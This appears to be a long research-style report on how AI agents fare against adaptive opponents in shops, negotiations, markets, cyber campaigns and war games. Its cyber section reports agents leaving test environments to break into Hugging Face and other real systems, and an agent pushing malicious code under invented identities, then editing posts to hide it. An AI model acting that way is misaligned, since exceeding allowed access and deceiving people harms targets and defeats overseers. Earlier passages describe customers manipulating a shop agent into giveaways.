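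Anthropic then let reporters at *The Wall Street Journal* test the set-ups from both phases. According to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026), the reporters talked the agent into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and all its stock.

These customers were unusually determined and had little to lose, whereas a customer who cheats an ordinary shop may face the police. Project Vend also had no human shopkeeper for comparison, though a human probably wouldn't have given away the whole stock. The results are still good evidence that the models of 2025 handled such customers badly. They don't show how much better newer models would do. They also don't show how much of the improvement in the second phase came from the model, because Anthropic changed the tools and instructions as well.

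A simulated market can separate these causes. In Microsoft's open-source *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), AI agents represent both customers and businesses, and researchers can use it to test how vulnerable agents are to manipulation. Researchers can run the same sale with an honest seller and a manipulative one, or change only the buyer's model, which isn't possible in an office shop.

Earlier experiments found that simple pressure tactics work on agents. *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* (2026) cites a study by Bianchi and colleagues in which an agent could improve its results by 20% with tactics such as pretending to be desperate. In another study, by Abdelnabi and colleagues, GPT-4 reached far fewer deals when some of the other agents were greedy or hostile.

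### Why a helpful agent gives in

Anthropic suspects that many of the shop's problems came from training the model to be helpful. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) offers a similar explanation for agents that concede too early. People tend to prefer agreeable answers, so a model trained on their preferences learns to agree with whoever it is talking to. When it answers a user's questions, it is usually talking to the person it should be helping, but in a shop it talks to customers while it is supposed to be working for the owner.

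This explanation is still a hypothesis. GPT-5 was also trained as a helpful assistant, yet it took most of the surplus from the students. This may be partly because a negotiation exercise states clearly whose side the agent is on, while a chat with a customer looks much more like ordinary assistance. Agreeableness also doesn't easily explain the onion contract, because an agent that bargains hard can still be unaware of an obscure law.

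Attempts to fix the problem have had mixed results:

- **Instructions.** Better prompts reduced the shop's unwise discounts. In *Project Deal*, by contrast, telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on its prices once the researchers accounted for the seller's asking price. Those instructions came from interviews of under ten minutes, whereas entrants in the negotiation competition could test and revise theirs for days.
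- **A supervising agent.** Anthropic added an AI chief executive, "Seymour Cash", to control the shop's spending. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Cash approved about eight requests for lenient treatment for every one it refused. It ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same blind spots.
- **Fixed procedures.** Making Claudius check costs and delivery times before quoting a price was among the most effective changes. It could also see what it had paid for each item and collect payment before ordering.
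- **Taking the price out of the model's hands.** The freight system in *Anchor-and-Resume* uses an ordinary program to calculate every offer, and the language model only writes the messages. A sad story can't then lower the price directly, but an opponent who works out the program's rule could exploit it.

Whether further training would help is harder to judge, because Anthropic didn't train a model specially for the shop. The most encouraging result is from the earlier experiment, where a small model learned to exploit GPT-OSS-120B but could not exploit an agent trained to handle such opponents. That experiment used simple games, in which the agent didn't have to decide whether a customer was telling the truth.

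### Holding a position for months

Researchers can score persuasion within minutes by asking people's opinion before and after a chat. Scoring how well an agent holds a position takes longer, and the other side learns from each concession. Suppose a flour wholesaler complains about rising costs and a bakery's agent accepts a 3% price increase. That may be reasonable once. But if the wholesaler learns that complaining works and gets five such increases in a year, the price rises by about 16%.

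Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants in the persuasion study again in September 2026, five to ten months after most of the opinion chats. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to a level too small to detect. Neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. A campaign would therefore probably have to keep talking to the same people, and the study can't show whether they would become harder to persuade.

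Most experiments on repeated bargaining use models on both sides. *The Memory Curse* (2026) had seven models play games of cooperation and conflict for 500 rounds, and found that remembering more of the past often made them cooperate less. *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (2026) studies how agents can adapt to an opponent over repeated negotiations. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026) lets agents carry their trust in each other from one negotiation to the next, and tests whether they can identify a hidden adversary. Even over hundreds of rounds, experiments between models don't test an agent against a human supplier who has months to think of a new approach.

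Project Vend comes closer, because the same employees dealt with the shop for months. When asking for discounts stopped working so well, they moved on to other tricks. Much of the shop's adaptation came from Anthropic, which kept changing the model, tools and instructions. The project therefore shows that developers can help an agent keep up with familiar tricks, but not that the agent can keep up by itself.

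Andon Labs, Anthropic's partner in the project, has since opened a real shop in San Francisco. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the company gave a Claude-based agent $100,000, two human employees and a three-year lease. Three years is long enough for suppliers and regular customers to learn the agent's habits. To find out whether the agent also learns the habits of suppliers and customers, Andon Labs would have to leave the model and its instructions unchanged for months at a time.

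## What happens when opponents learn from the same data?

Only a shop's regular customers can learn its agent's habits, but every trader in a financial market can study the same price records. A profitable pattern therefore tends to weaken once enough traders find it. Some AI systems have still made money in betting markets, probably because they gather news faster and more widely than most bettors. Most of the language models that traded shares or cryptocurrency on their own in public contests lost money.

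### Where the idea comes from

In an anti-inductive domain, a pattern stops working once enough participants learn it and act on it. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2009), in *Markets are Anti-Inductive*, illustrates this with a biased coin that has landed heads on all nine flips. A standard rule for estimating probabilities puts the chance of another head at (9 + 1) ÷ (9 + 2), or 91%. In finance, he says, the odds are probably back to fifty-fifty if everyone else saw the same flips.

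He was exaggerating for comic effect, and a reader explained in a comment beneath the post what would really change. The coin stays biased, but a ticket that pays £1 for heads ends up costing 91p. Someone who buys the ticket can expect no profit, even though the forecast is good. To make money, an agent has to be more accurate than the price.

The economist Robert Lucas made a related argument about governments in 1976. Uneasy Money's *The Lucas Critique Revisited* (2013) explains that policymakers can't count on a relationship in past data to last once they adopt a policy that exploits it. For example, unemployment has often been low when inflation was high, so a government might let prices rise to create jobs. Once workers and firms expect higher prices, they set wages to match, and the extra jobs disappear. A pattern can therefore break even without an opponent who wants the government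 to fail. Lucas thought the economic models of his day were well designed for short-term forecasting but could not show what a new policy would do.

Markets can't remove every pattern, though. If they did, nobody would earn anything by looking for one, so people would stop looking and the patterns would return. Grossman and Stiglitz, in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*, worked out in 1980 how much has to remain. In their model, traders can pay to learn something about a share's future return, or pay nothing and infer what they can from its price. As more traders pay, their buying and selling makes the price more informative, and the advantage of paying shrinks. The market settles when paying and not paying are equally attractive. At that point,

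share of the information that the price doesn't reveal = (e^(2ac) − 1) ÷ n,

where c is the cost of the information, a is how strongly traders dislike risk, and n is how much of the share's return the information predicts, relative to the part that nobody can predict. If a × c is 0.05 and n is 1, the price leaves out 10.5% of the information. If the cost then halves, the price leaves out only 5.1%. Cheap AI research should therefore make prices more accurate and leave less profit for everyone, including the owners of the AI.

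### A rise every Friday

Suppose a share always closes at £100 on Wednesday and Thursday, rises to £101 on Friday, and falls back over the weekend. This is how the pattern might disappear:

| Stage | Wednesday | Thursday | Friday | Gain from buying on Thursday and selling on Friday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has noticed | £100.00 | £100.00 | £101.00 | 1.0% |
| Some traders buy on Thursday | £100.00 | £100.60 | £101.00 | 0.4% |
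| Others buy on Wednesday to get in first | £100.60 | £101.00 | £101.00 | 0% |
| Only outdated programs still rush to buy on Thursday | £101.00 | £101.30 | £101.00 | −0.3% |

The Friday price rise first moves to an earlier day and then vanishes. A program trained on ten years of the old prices would still buy every Thursday. It would pass a test on old Fridays left out of its training data, because the pattern was real in those years, but that test can't account for traders who have learned the pattern since.

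By the last stage, the program is predictable as well as wrong. Another trader who already owns the share can sell it to the program for £101.30 on Thursday, buy it back for £101 on Friday, and keep 30p. The program has the same weakness as a player who always chooses rock, except that its strategy was profitable when the program learned it.

### How fast published patterns fade

Yudkowsky gives the real example of the Dow Jones share index, which tended to fall on Fridays and rise on Mondays until someone published the pattern. McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, measured how commonly patterns fade in this way. They took 97 patterns, such as the tendency of shares that have recently done well to keep doing well, from 80 academic studies. For most patterns, they calculated the return from buying the fifth of shares with the highest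 expected returns under the pattern and betting against the fifth with the lowest.

| Period | Average return per month |
|---|---|
| Years covered by the original study | 0.582% |
| After those years but before publication | 0.402% |
| After publication | 0.264% |

McLean and Pontiff compared each pattern's returns with its own earlier record. Returns had already fallen 26% before publication, and after it they were 58% below that record. Some of the first drop came from a few patterns that were flukes, which would have faded even if no trader had learned anything. McLean and Pontiff attribute at least the other 32 percentage points to traders who learned from the published papers. Trading in the relevant shares also increased after publication, which supports this explanation.

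The patterns weakened but did not vanish over an average of 13 years after publication, so Yudkowsky's line that whatever traders believe in "stops being real" is too strong. Returns fell less for shares that were costly or risky to trade, where other traders have less reason to compete. They fell more for patterns that needed only price and trading records, which are also the easiest data to give an AI system. The study's data end in 2013, so they can't show whether AI has made patterns fade faster.

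### What an agent can rely on

An agent could get an advantage from patterns in past data, from gathering information faster or more widely than its rivals, or from learning during the contest.

Language models learn patterns from their training data, but rivals can train on much of the same data. Those patterns also get older between a model's releases, while other traders adjust.

An advantage in gathering information should last longer because there is new information every day. An agent that reads a court ruling ten minutes before its rivals can profit, and can do the same with the next ruling. The best AI forecasting systems have this advantage. The Hindustan Times reports that the British startup Mantic gives its system specialist data from behind paywalls, while Preseen tries to score pundits' track records to decide which to use. But rivals can catch up here too. When Alexander tried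 FutureSearch's system for *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a forecast took five minutes and cost $8, which anyone betting against FutureSearch could afford.

Learning during the contest would help most against opponents who adapt, but it is the ability that agents have least been shown to have. An agent can reread a record of its own trades, but the small models in the 2,000-hand poker matches showed no clear sign of adapting. The measure could have missed quick learning. In forecasting, developers do much of the learning between contests, by rerunning their systems on old questions. The old records can't show how other traders would have reacted to the system's bets, which is the problem Lucas identified.

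### Betting with real money

The largest reported success was on Kalshi, an American site where people bet on events. Someone at Preseen used AI tools to turn $35 into $1.94 million there in seven months. Hürriyet Daily News identifies this person as Preseen's co-founder Theo Summer, and the Hindustan Times reports that the return was the sixth-best in Kalshi's history.

Luck alone is an unlikely explanation. If every bet were fairly priced, $35 would be worth $35 on average under any betting strategy, so the chance of reaching $1.94 million could be no higher than 35 ÷ 1,940,000, or about 1 in 55,000. Kalshi and its rival Polymarket have millions of users, so a few could reach that sum by luck if enough of them kept betting everything they had. But few people bet like that, and someone who made hundreds of small bets would have a much lower chance. Some of the skill may have been Summer's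 own, though, since a person with AI tools can still choose the bets.

Growth at that rate couldn't continue, because another seven months of it would have produced more than $100 billion. The founder told Alexander that the easy money on Kalshi was limited and his AI had already taken it. Other people with similar systems had also started to compete with him.

Many of the bettors on the other side are probably not experts. Sports betting makes up more than 70% of Kalshi's activity, according to the Financial Mail (2026), and plenty of fans bet for fun. A very hard-working person can also do well. Logan Sudeith, a 25-year-old former risk analyst, told Michigan Public (2026) that he spent about 100 hours a week on Kalshi and Polymarket and had made $100,000 in the previous month. An AI system's profits on these sites therefore show that it can beat the average bettor, but not that it can beat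 skilled opponents who study it.

A few opponents have information that public research would not reveal. In 2026, Fortune published a report that prosecutors had brought insider trading charges after a Google employee made more than $1.2 million on Polymarket.

FutureSearch's results on Kalshi are more modest. Between June and September 2026, its portfolio grew by 6% from an initial $100,000. That gain could easily be luck. Someone with no skill who made 36 separate $1,000 bets at even odds would gain at least $6,000 about one time in five. If FutureSearch instead made hundreds of much smaller bets, the same gain would be better evidence of skill. The company also claims to have beaten the stock market by 25% with a portfolio designed not to depend on whether the market rises or falls. Alexander believes the claim but acknowledges the result could be luck.

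Companies have good reason to advertise such gains but not losses, so for every reported success, many other people could have lost money using AI systems without reporting it.

### Trading contests between models

A contest that publishes every result avoids this problem. In Alpha Arena, the startup Nof1 gives language models real money and lets them trade without human help. Six models started its first season in October 2025 with $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency. After less than two weeks, DeepSeek was up 126% and Qwen 108%, while GPT-5 and Gemini had lost almost 60%, according to bb.lv's *Интеллектуальное искусство* (2025). By the end of the season in early November, Qwen had overtaken DeepSeek, whose profit had shrunk, as HeadTopics' *GPT-5 และ Gemini พ่ายแพ้ในการแข่งขัน Alpha Arena ของ Nof1 บน Hyperliquid* reports. The other four models lost money.

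One explanation in bb.lv is that DeepSeek's links to a Chinese hedge fund gave it better financial training. But Qwen, which has no such link, finished first after making risky bets with borrowed money. Standings that change this much in a few weeks are weak evidence of skill.

In the next season the models traded American technology shares. Business Standard's *AI bots auditioning for Wall Street trading are mostly losing money* describes four two-week contests in which eight models each started with $10,000. Together they lost about a third of the money, and only 6 of the 32 results were profitable. The best result came from Grok 4.20, in a contest where the models could see how their rivals were doing. It made 158 trades, while Qwen made 1,418 with the same instructions.

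The difficulty of predicting prices can't fully explain such large losses. Someone who picked shares at random would on average do about as well as the market, minus the cost of trading. That cost can be high for a model that trades constantly. For example, if each trade involved the whole account and cost 0.03% of it, 158 trades would use up less than 5% of the money and 1,418 trades about 35%. Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, says the models trade too often, mistime their trades and misjudge how much to stake. One of the contests involved heavy borrowing, which magnifies losses. Better software around the model could prevent many of these mistakes, so the losses are weak evidence that opponents who learn limit what AI agents can do.

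The blog Flat Circle, which Business Standard cites, followed 11 contests involving markets. At least one model made money in every contest, so reporting only the winners would have made all 11 look like successes. The median model made money in only two. If eight models with no skill each had an even chance of a profit, at least one would make money 99.6% of the time.

### When traders use the same model

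Suppose a contract costs 40p and pays £1 if a bill passes, and a popular model estimates a 50% chance that it will. Traders who use the model buy until the price reaches 50p. If the model is right, the first buyers can expect a profit of about 10p a contract and the last buyers almost none. If the true chance is 40%, everyone who bought above 40p has overpaid. Anyone who knows about the model's error can sell its users a contract worth 40p for up to 50p.

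Users of the same model may all sell at the same time. HeadTopics gives this warning about TradingAgents, a free trading program, and cites the "flash crash" of May 2010, when automated trading contributed to a fall of more than 1,000 points in the Dow within minutes. TradingAgents has 124,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, but stars are a kind of bookmark, so the figure doesn't show how many people trade with the program. The risk of sudden group selling may be lower when traders use a variety of models, because different models can behave differently. In Alpha Arena's latest contests, Claude mostly bet on prices rising, while Gemini also bet on them falling.

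Grossman and Stiglitz's model suggests that trading could also dwindle if information becomes so cheap that nearly everyone has it, because traders would then agree on what a share is worth and have less reason to trade. Veniamin Veselovsky, Preseen's other co-founder, told Hürriyet Daily News that AI forecasting systems would soon dominate betting sites, perhaps leaving ordinary bettors with little chance of a profit. If those bettors keep losing and leave, the AI systems will have only each other to bet against.

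### Which other fields work like this?

A pattern disappears when people can gain by acting on it and their actions change it. Patterns in share prices meet both conditions unusually well, because anyone with an account can buy within seconds and everyone sees the new price.

Competitors respond to opportunities more slowly in ordinary business than in the stock market. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2017) gives the example of a city with many rich people who love Thai food and plenty of skilled Thai chefs. As with shares, somebody has probably acted on the opportunity already, by opening good Thai restaurants there. But opening a restaurant takes months, so an agent that notices a real gap could help its owner profit for a year or more before rivals arrive.

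Spam and fraud also fit the definition. If an email filter blocks "free money", spammers write "fr3e m0ney". If a bank checks card payments above £500, thieves spend £490. But the two sides don't learn from the same data. The bank sees millions of payments, while a thief mostly sees whether their own payments went through. A thief also has to get the money out, which limits how much they can change their behaviour. The patterns a bank finds may therefore stay useful longer than those a trader finds, though the bank still has to keep updating them.

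In war, a pattern may end the first time an enemy exploits it. If a convoy leaves at dawn every day and the enemy ambushes it, its commander will probably choose another time the next day. An agent planning a second ambush would have little data, because each side hides its plans and may create false patterns. The agent would need to work out what the commander now expects, and it couldn't learn that from past convoy times.

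Many valuable tasks have no opponent who learns. Predicting the load on a bridge doesn't change the load, and translating one repair manual well doesn't make the next one harder to translate. A bakery that sells more bread before every bank holiday can use that pattern year after year. A rival that notices the pattern may take some of the customers, but people will still want more bread before the holiday.

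## How do agents fare in long campaigns against defenders?

AI agents have broken into real organisations that weren't expecting them. In the best-documented cases, the attack ended soon after somebody noticed it, so there is little evidence on whether an agent can sustain an attack for weeks against defenders who know it is there.

### How a campaign differs from a puzzle

Many tests of hacking skill are puzzles. An agent gets access to a computer with a weakness and has to find a hidden piece of text, called a flag, which proves that it got in. The computer stays the same while the agent works, and the agent loses only time when an attempt fails.

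A real hacking operation has many stages. Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking skills, estimates in its scoring guide *Introducing SOLVE+* that an operation can take an expert weeks or months. During that time the defender can notice the attack and change the network. A careless step that would be harmless on an undefended practice system can lead a company to change every password. The intruder's stolen passwords then stop working, and a month of progress can be lost.

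In tests described in RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, one AI model saved time and money by building on progress another model had already made. An organisation that only partly repairs its systems may leave the next intruder a similar head start.

### "The Last Ones"

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network, "The Last Ones", to test longer attacks. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6.

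A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, the rise from three to six could be luck, but the newer version also completed 3 of 10 attempts at a second network that no model had completed before, which suggests a real improvement.

Neither network had active defenders or defensive software. The agent also started with access to the networks and was not penalised for triggering alerts. AISI therefore could not say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. In July, AISI reported that its simulated networks still had no active defenders or penalties for alerts, though it plans to add defences.

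Suppose, for illustration, that defenders have a 5% chance of noticing each of the 32 steps and shut the agent out whenever they do. Only 0.95³² ≈ 19% of attempts would go unnoticed, so an agent that otherwise succeeds 60% of the time would succeed about 12% of the time. It could try again, but the defenders would now be looking for it. Real defenders might ignore an alarm, and an agent that expected to be watched might be more careful, so the true effect could be larger or smaller.

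Newer models carry out long attacks more reliably, but may not be better at hiding them. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compared that model with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Average success on long attack scenarios rose from 27% to 59%. Success on evasion tasks hardly changed, from 51% to 52%, but these figures are rough because the evasion tasks were only part of a set of 22, which also covered two other subjects. Astra made no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

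### Tests against a live defender

Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues had an agent attack simulated networks with and without an AI defender (*Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, 2026). The table shows the results when Claude Opus 4.6 was both attacker and defender. The first two networks had flags to capture, and in the other two the researchers counted the computers the attacker fully controlled.

| Network | No defender | AI defender |
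|---|---|---|
| 6 computers, one-hour limit | 6 of 6 flags | 0 of 6 flags |
| 30 computers, one-hour limit | 20 of 30 flags | 0 of 30 flags |
| Company exercise | 11 of 13 computers in 4 h 11 min | 6 of 13 computers in 12 h 9 min |
| Military exercise | 16 computers in about 48 hours | None in 6 h 53 min |

In the first two rows, the defender could control every computer on the network. When it protected only one computer, the attacker still captured 4 of the 6 flags on the small network and 18 to 21 of the 30 on the larger one. In the company exercise, the attacker won despite the defender, but took almost three times as long. The defender had secured most of the network but overlooked one important part.

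The two zeros and the "none" are weaker evidence than they seem. On the 30-computer network, the defender succeeded by making every server unreachable, which would also shut out legitimate users. In the military exercise, the attacker that faced no defender had about seven times as long as the one that did. Its first session lasted 4 hours and 10 minutes and captured only three computers, so a comparison over similar periods would show a much smaller effect than a drop from sixteen to none.

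The defender in the two exercises also had a 30-minute head start, a full description of the network and the administrators' passwords. Some of that advantage is realistic, since organisations should know their own networks better than an intruder does. The advantage may also be decisive. *Blue wins if we cheat (and that's fair)* (Khanna, 2026) describes an experiment in which an attacking agent easily beat a defending one until the researchers gave the defender information about its own network.

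The quality of the defender also matters. A smaller model defending the company network noticed the attacker after about 20 minutes, compared with about two hours for Opus 4.6. But the smaller model changed no passwords and locked itself out in the fourth hour, and the attacker captured 11 of 13 computers, as many as with no defender. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues ran each defended exercise only once with each model. Most of the researchers work for a security company or for the firm that supplied the exercises. The longest match lasted half a day, too short to show how either side would adapt over weeks.

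People have tested AI defenders too. In April 2026, a team of up to 32 Claude agents entered the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, a two-day American contest in which security veterans attack networks and student teams protect them. According to The Star's *AI and humans battle it out in a cybersecurity showdown* (2026), the agents worked mostly on their own and came seventh of 11 teams. The other ten were student teams that had won regional contests.

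This is some evidence of a limit relative to people, but the teams didn't face identical opponents. Two of the veterans attacked the agents while their colleagues attacked the students. Those two relied so heavily on Claude that they sometimes left it working while they went for lunch, and during one such break it found an opening and broke in by itself. In February 2025, Claude had come 10th of 28 in a regional qualifier, but Anthropic notes that the attackers there targeted it less aggressively than they targeted the human teams. The opposition in the 2026 final was also stronger, so comparing the two placings can't show how much the agents improved.

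### Attacks on real organisations

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude for espionage. The group targeted about thirty organisations and broke into a small number of them. Claude agents did most of the work, but people chose the targets and made the main decisions. Claude sometimes reported secrets that turned out to be public, so the attackers had to check its results. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September, and over the next ten days it closed the group's accounts and warned the targets. Anthropic could cut off the group's access because the model ran on its servers, but closing accounts would not have stopped a group running an open-weight model on its own computers.

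In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data, without a person directing them. OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills when some of them left the test environment and searched Hugging Face's systems for the answers, Fortune (2026) reported. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* puts the attack at 17,600 actions over four and a half days. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's working servers and took full control of at least one, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The only customer content they accessed was five datasets that seem to be connected with the test, according to a statement quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

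On 16 July, Hugging Face announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had itself detected the intrusion and responded to it earlier that week. OpenAI took longer to discover its own part. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), OpenAI asked for the login credentials involved to be cancelled and learned that they already had been. OpenAI later acknowledged that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

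OpenAI's disclosure prompted other developers to look for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations during tests. Anthropic found these cases later, when it reviewed its records.

Of the incidents described here that were disclosed in 2025 and 2026, only one, from AISI's own tests, clearly involved an agent that kept trying after it met resistance. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 attempts at a simulated attack, with open internet access and the developers' safety filters switched off. In 10 of those attempts, between 25 and 28 July 2026, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions.

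In the most serious sequence, a Mythos 5 agent offered malicious code to a public software project and used invented identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. When someone challenged the agent in public, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless and considered returning under a new name. AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic on the morning of 28 July, and staff ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. AISI found no resulting harm, but warns that several cases came close to it and that avoiding it depended on people being vigilant.

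### Surprise and resistance

These cases show that agents can succeed outside simulations. Agents reached dozens of servers at Hugging Face, a technology company with its own security systems. An attacker also doesn't always need to win a long contest, because removing it on the fifth day doesn't undo the theft if it copied the company's secrets in the first four.

There is much less evidence that agents succeed against alert defenders, partly because they seldom faced them for long. AISI stopped its agent soon after the maintainer's refusal, and nobody knows whether a new identity would have worked. The Hugging Face agents were looking for answers to a test and had no reason to stay once they had them. A Hugging Face employee who helped write its technical report said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously. An agent told to stay hidden, or to return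 after being removed, might have done better or worse.

The record includes only campaigns that somebody noticed. IAPS's *Detecting Offensive Cyber Agents* predicts that attacks by agents will be far harder to detect than traditional ones. If so, the most successful campaigns may be missing from the record. An undetected agent also doesn't have to beat defenders who respond, so poor results against alert defenders would be less reassuring.

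Criminals' use of AI suggests that long intrusions by agents are still uncommon. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that had used its models maliciously and found that 67.3% had used AI to prepare for attacks, for example by writing malware, while only 6.5% had used it to move deeper into a network they had already entered. These figures cover only users Anthropic caught, and the most capable attackers may be harder to catch or may use other models.

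### Defenders with the same models

Hugging Face detected the agents' intrusion with a monitoring system that uses language models to separate important security signals from routine ones, SecurityBrief UK reports. The company then used AI agents to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events, reconstruct what had happened, and separate real damage from decoys. At ten seconds per event, one person would need about 47 hours to read that log.

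Defenders can also use agents to find weaknesses before an attacker does. In a two-week trial, AISI staff used several models to search a test copy of their research platform for weaknesses. They found and fixed several problems, including one that would have let an intruder impersonate other users. At Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, researchers used Claude to stage attacks on a detailed simulation of a water treatment plant. Anthropic, their partner in the project, says this took far less time than a human expert would have needed.

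Planning a defence still seems to need people. *Evaluation of AI Agent Accelerated Cyber Operations Planning* compared an AI agent's plans with those of 17 expert human teams given the same exercise. It concluded that AI can make planning much faster, but that people and machines need to work together in a complex network.

These results don't show whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI agents. Both can use the same models. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues describe an earlier contest by Balassone and colleagues that found no statistically significant difference between the performance of AI attackers and AI defenders. An attacker needs only one weakness that the defender has missed, as the company exercise showed, but the defender knows the network and can change it.

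Timing could give one side a temporary advantage. In April 2026, Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to a few trusted organisations because it might give malicious hackers an advantage. Within a month, GPT-5.5 was nearly as good at finding and exploiting software flaws, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). A few weeks may be long enough to find a flaw, but large organisations often need longer to fix every system that has it.

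### War games

War and diplomacy usually lack the fairly clear score of a security exercise, in which the organisers can count the computers each side controls. In early 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in simulated crises. The models played 21 games, always against each other, and at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of them.

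That result is alarming, but it doesn't show whether the models are good strategists, because the designer of a war game chooses the rules that determine who wins. If a model threatens a nuclear strike and its opponent gives up some territory, the model has done well in the game, but in a real crisis the other government might have struck first. Nobody can check which is more likely, since no two nuclear powers have fought a nuclear war. Military experts could judge the moves instead, but they disagree about how well such threats work.

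Matches between models also leave out opponents who think differently. If all three models expect threats to work, they may give in to each other's threats more often than a human leader would, or escalate in situations where people would look for a way out. Putting experienced officers and diplomats in the same positions against the same models would show whether people choose differently, but not whose choices were better.

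## Do people do better, or is the ceiling low for everyone?

People also struggle with much of the work that agents do badly. Political experts have a poor record at long-range forecasting, most people can barely tell lies from the truth, and most professional fund managers earn less than the market average. If an agent fails at the same things, the reason may have little to do with AI. But people become skilled at some adversarial work, such as poker, and their failures elsewhere don't prove that better performance is impossible.

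### Forecasters, lie detectors and fund managers

For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from 284 experts and waited years to see which came true. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Kahneman and Klein report that the experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers at long-term political forecasts. They conclude that the task is impossible because history is too complex. To illustrate this, they imagine that the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. The twentieth century would surely have gone very differently, but nobody can say how.

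The tie between experts and newspaper readers doesn't prove that the ceiling is low for everyone, since they would also tie if there were useful patterns that the experts hadn't learned. Superforecasters reliably do better than other people on questions that resolve within about a year, though their skill may not extend to questions that take a decade.

People are also poor at detecting lies. Bond and DePaulo combined the results of many experiments in 2006 and found that people were right about 54% of the time, when guessing would have been right 50% of the time. If ten of 100 customers were lying, a shopkeeper with that accuracy would catch about five of them and wrongly suspect about 41 of the honest customers. But a shopkeeper can check a claim before acting on it, and can refuse to give away a PlayStation without knowing whether the customer is lying, so this doesn't excuse the agent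 that ran Anthropic's shop.

Fund managers have the best-documented record. Among actively managed American funds that invest in large companies, 79% did worse than the S&P 500, an index of such companies, in 2025, and 67% did worse in the first half of 2026 (S&P Dow Jones Indices, *SPIVA U.S.*, 2026). S&P Dow Jones Indices earns money from funds that track its indices, so it has an interest in the comparison, but other comparisons show similar results. *European Active/Passive Barometer* (Gorbatikov and Garcia-Zarate, 2026) compared active funds with real index-tracking funds, which also charge fees. Only 28.4% of active share funds succeeded over the year to June 2026, and 11.9% over ten years. In New Zealand, every active global share fund trailed its index over ten years (Radio New Zealand, *All active funds ‘underperform’ for year, data shows*, 2026).

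Fees explain only part of this. In 2025, 67% of institutional accounts invested in large companies trailed the S&P 500 even before fees, according to S&P Dow Jones Indices' *SPIVA Institutional Scorecard Year-End 2025*. Past success is also a poor guide to skill. If luck alone decided the results, one in sixteen of the funds in one year's top half would stay there for each of the next four years. The firm's *U.S. Persistence Scorecard Year-End 2024* found that an even smaller share of U.S. stock funds did so.

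But these averages can't show how high the ceiling is. Before costs, investors as a group earn exactly what the market earns, so one can beat it only if another falls behind. If every manager became twice as skilled, about as many would still trail the index. Gertjan Verdickt, a finance lecturer, told Radio New Zealand that some research has found skilled managers who outperform by picking shares in good times and timing the market in bad ones. An AI system better than all of them could outperform too, at least until its rivals caught up.

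### When experience produces skill

Klein had spent much of his career studying experts whose intuition worked, while Kahneman had studied intuition that failed. They expected to disagree but settled on the same two conditions for skill. A setting must contain reliable cues about what will happen, and people must get enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn those cues.

Nurses in newborn intensive care have both reliable cues and practice with feedback. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive, although at first they couldn't explain how. A share trader gets plenty of practice but few reliable cues, because the price already reflects most public information. Other jobs lack feedback. Collins points out in *Expertise* that admissions officers typically don't see how their choices turn out, and that a manager may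 handle few mergers in a career.

People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls a learning environment "kind" when its feedback is accurate and "wicked" when it is misleading. He gives the example of an early twentieth-century doctor who had a feeling about which patients would develop typhoid. The doctor checked by touching their tongues, and because he didn't wash his hands between patients, he infected them and grew more confident with each new case.

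People can be skilled at tasks that involve an opponent. Kahneman and Klein say that poker and warfare offer reliable cues, even though the outcomes are uncertain. A good poker player loses many hands but still makes better bets than a weak one. So the difficulty of poker can't explain why general language models lose to specialised programs.

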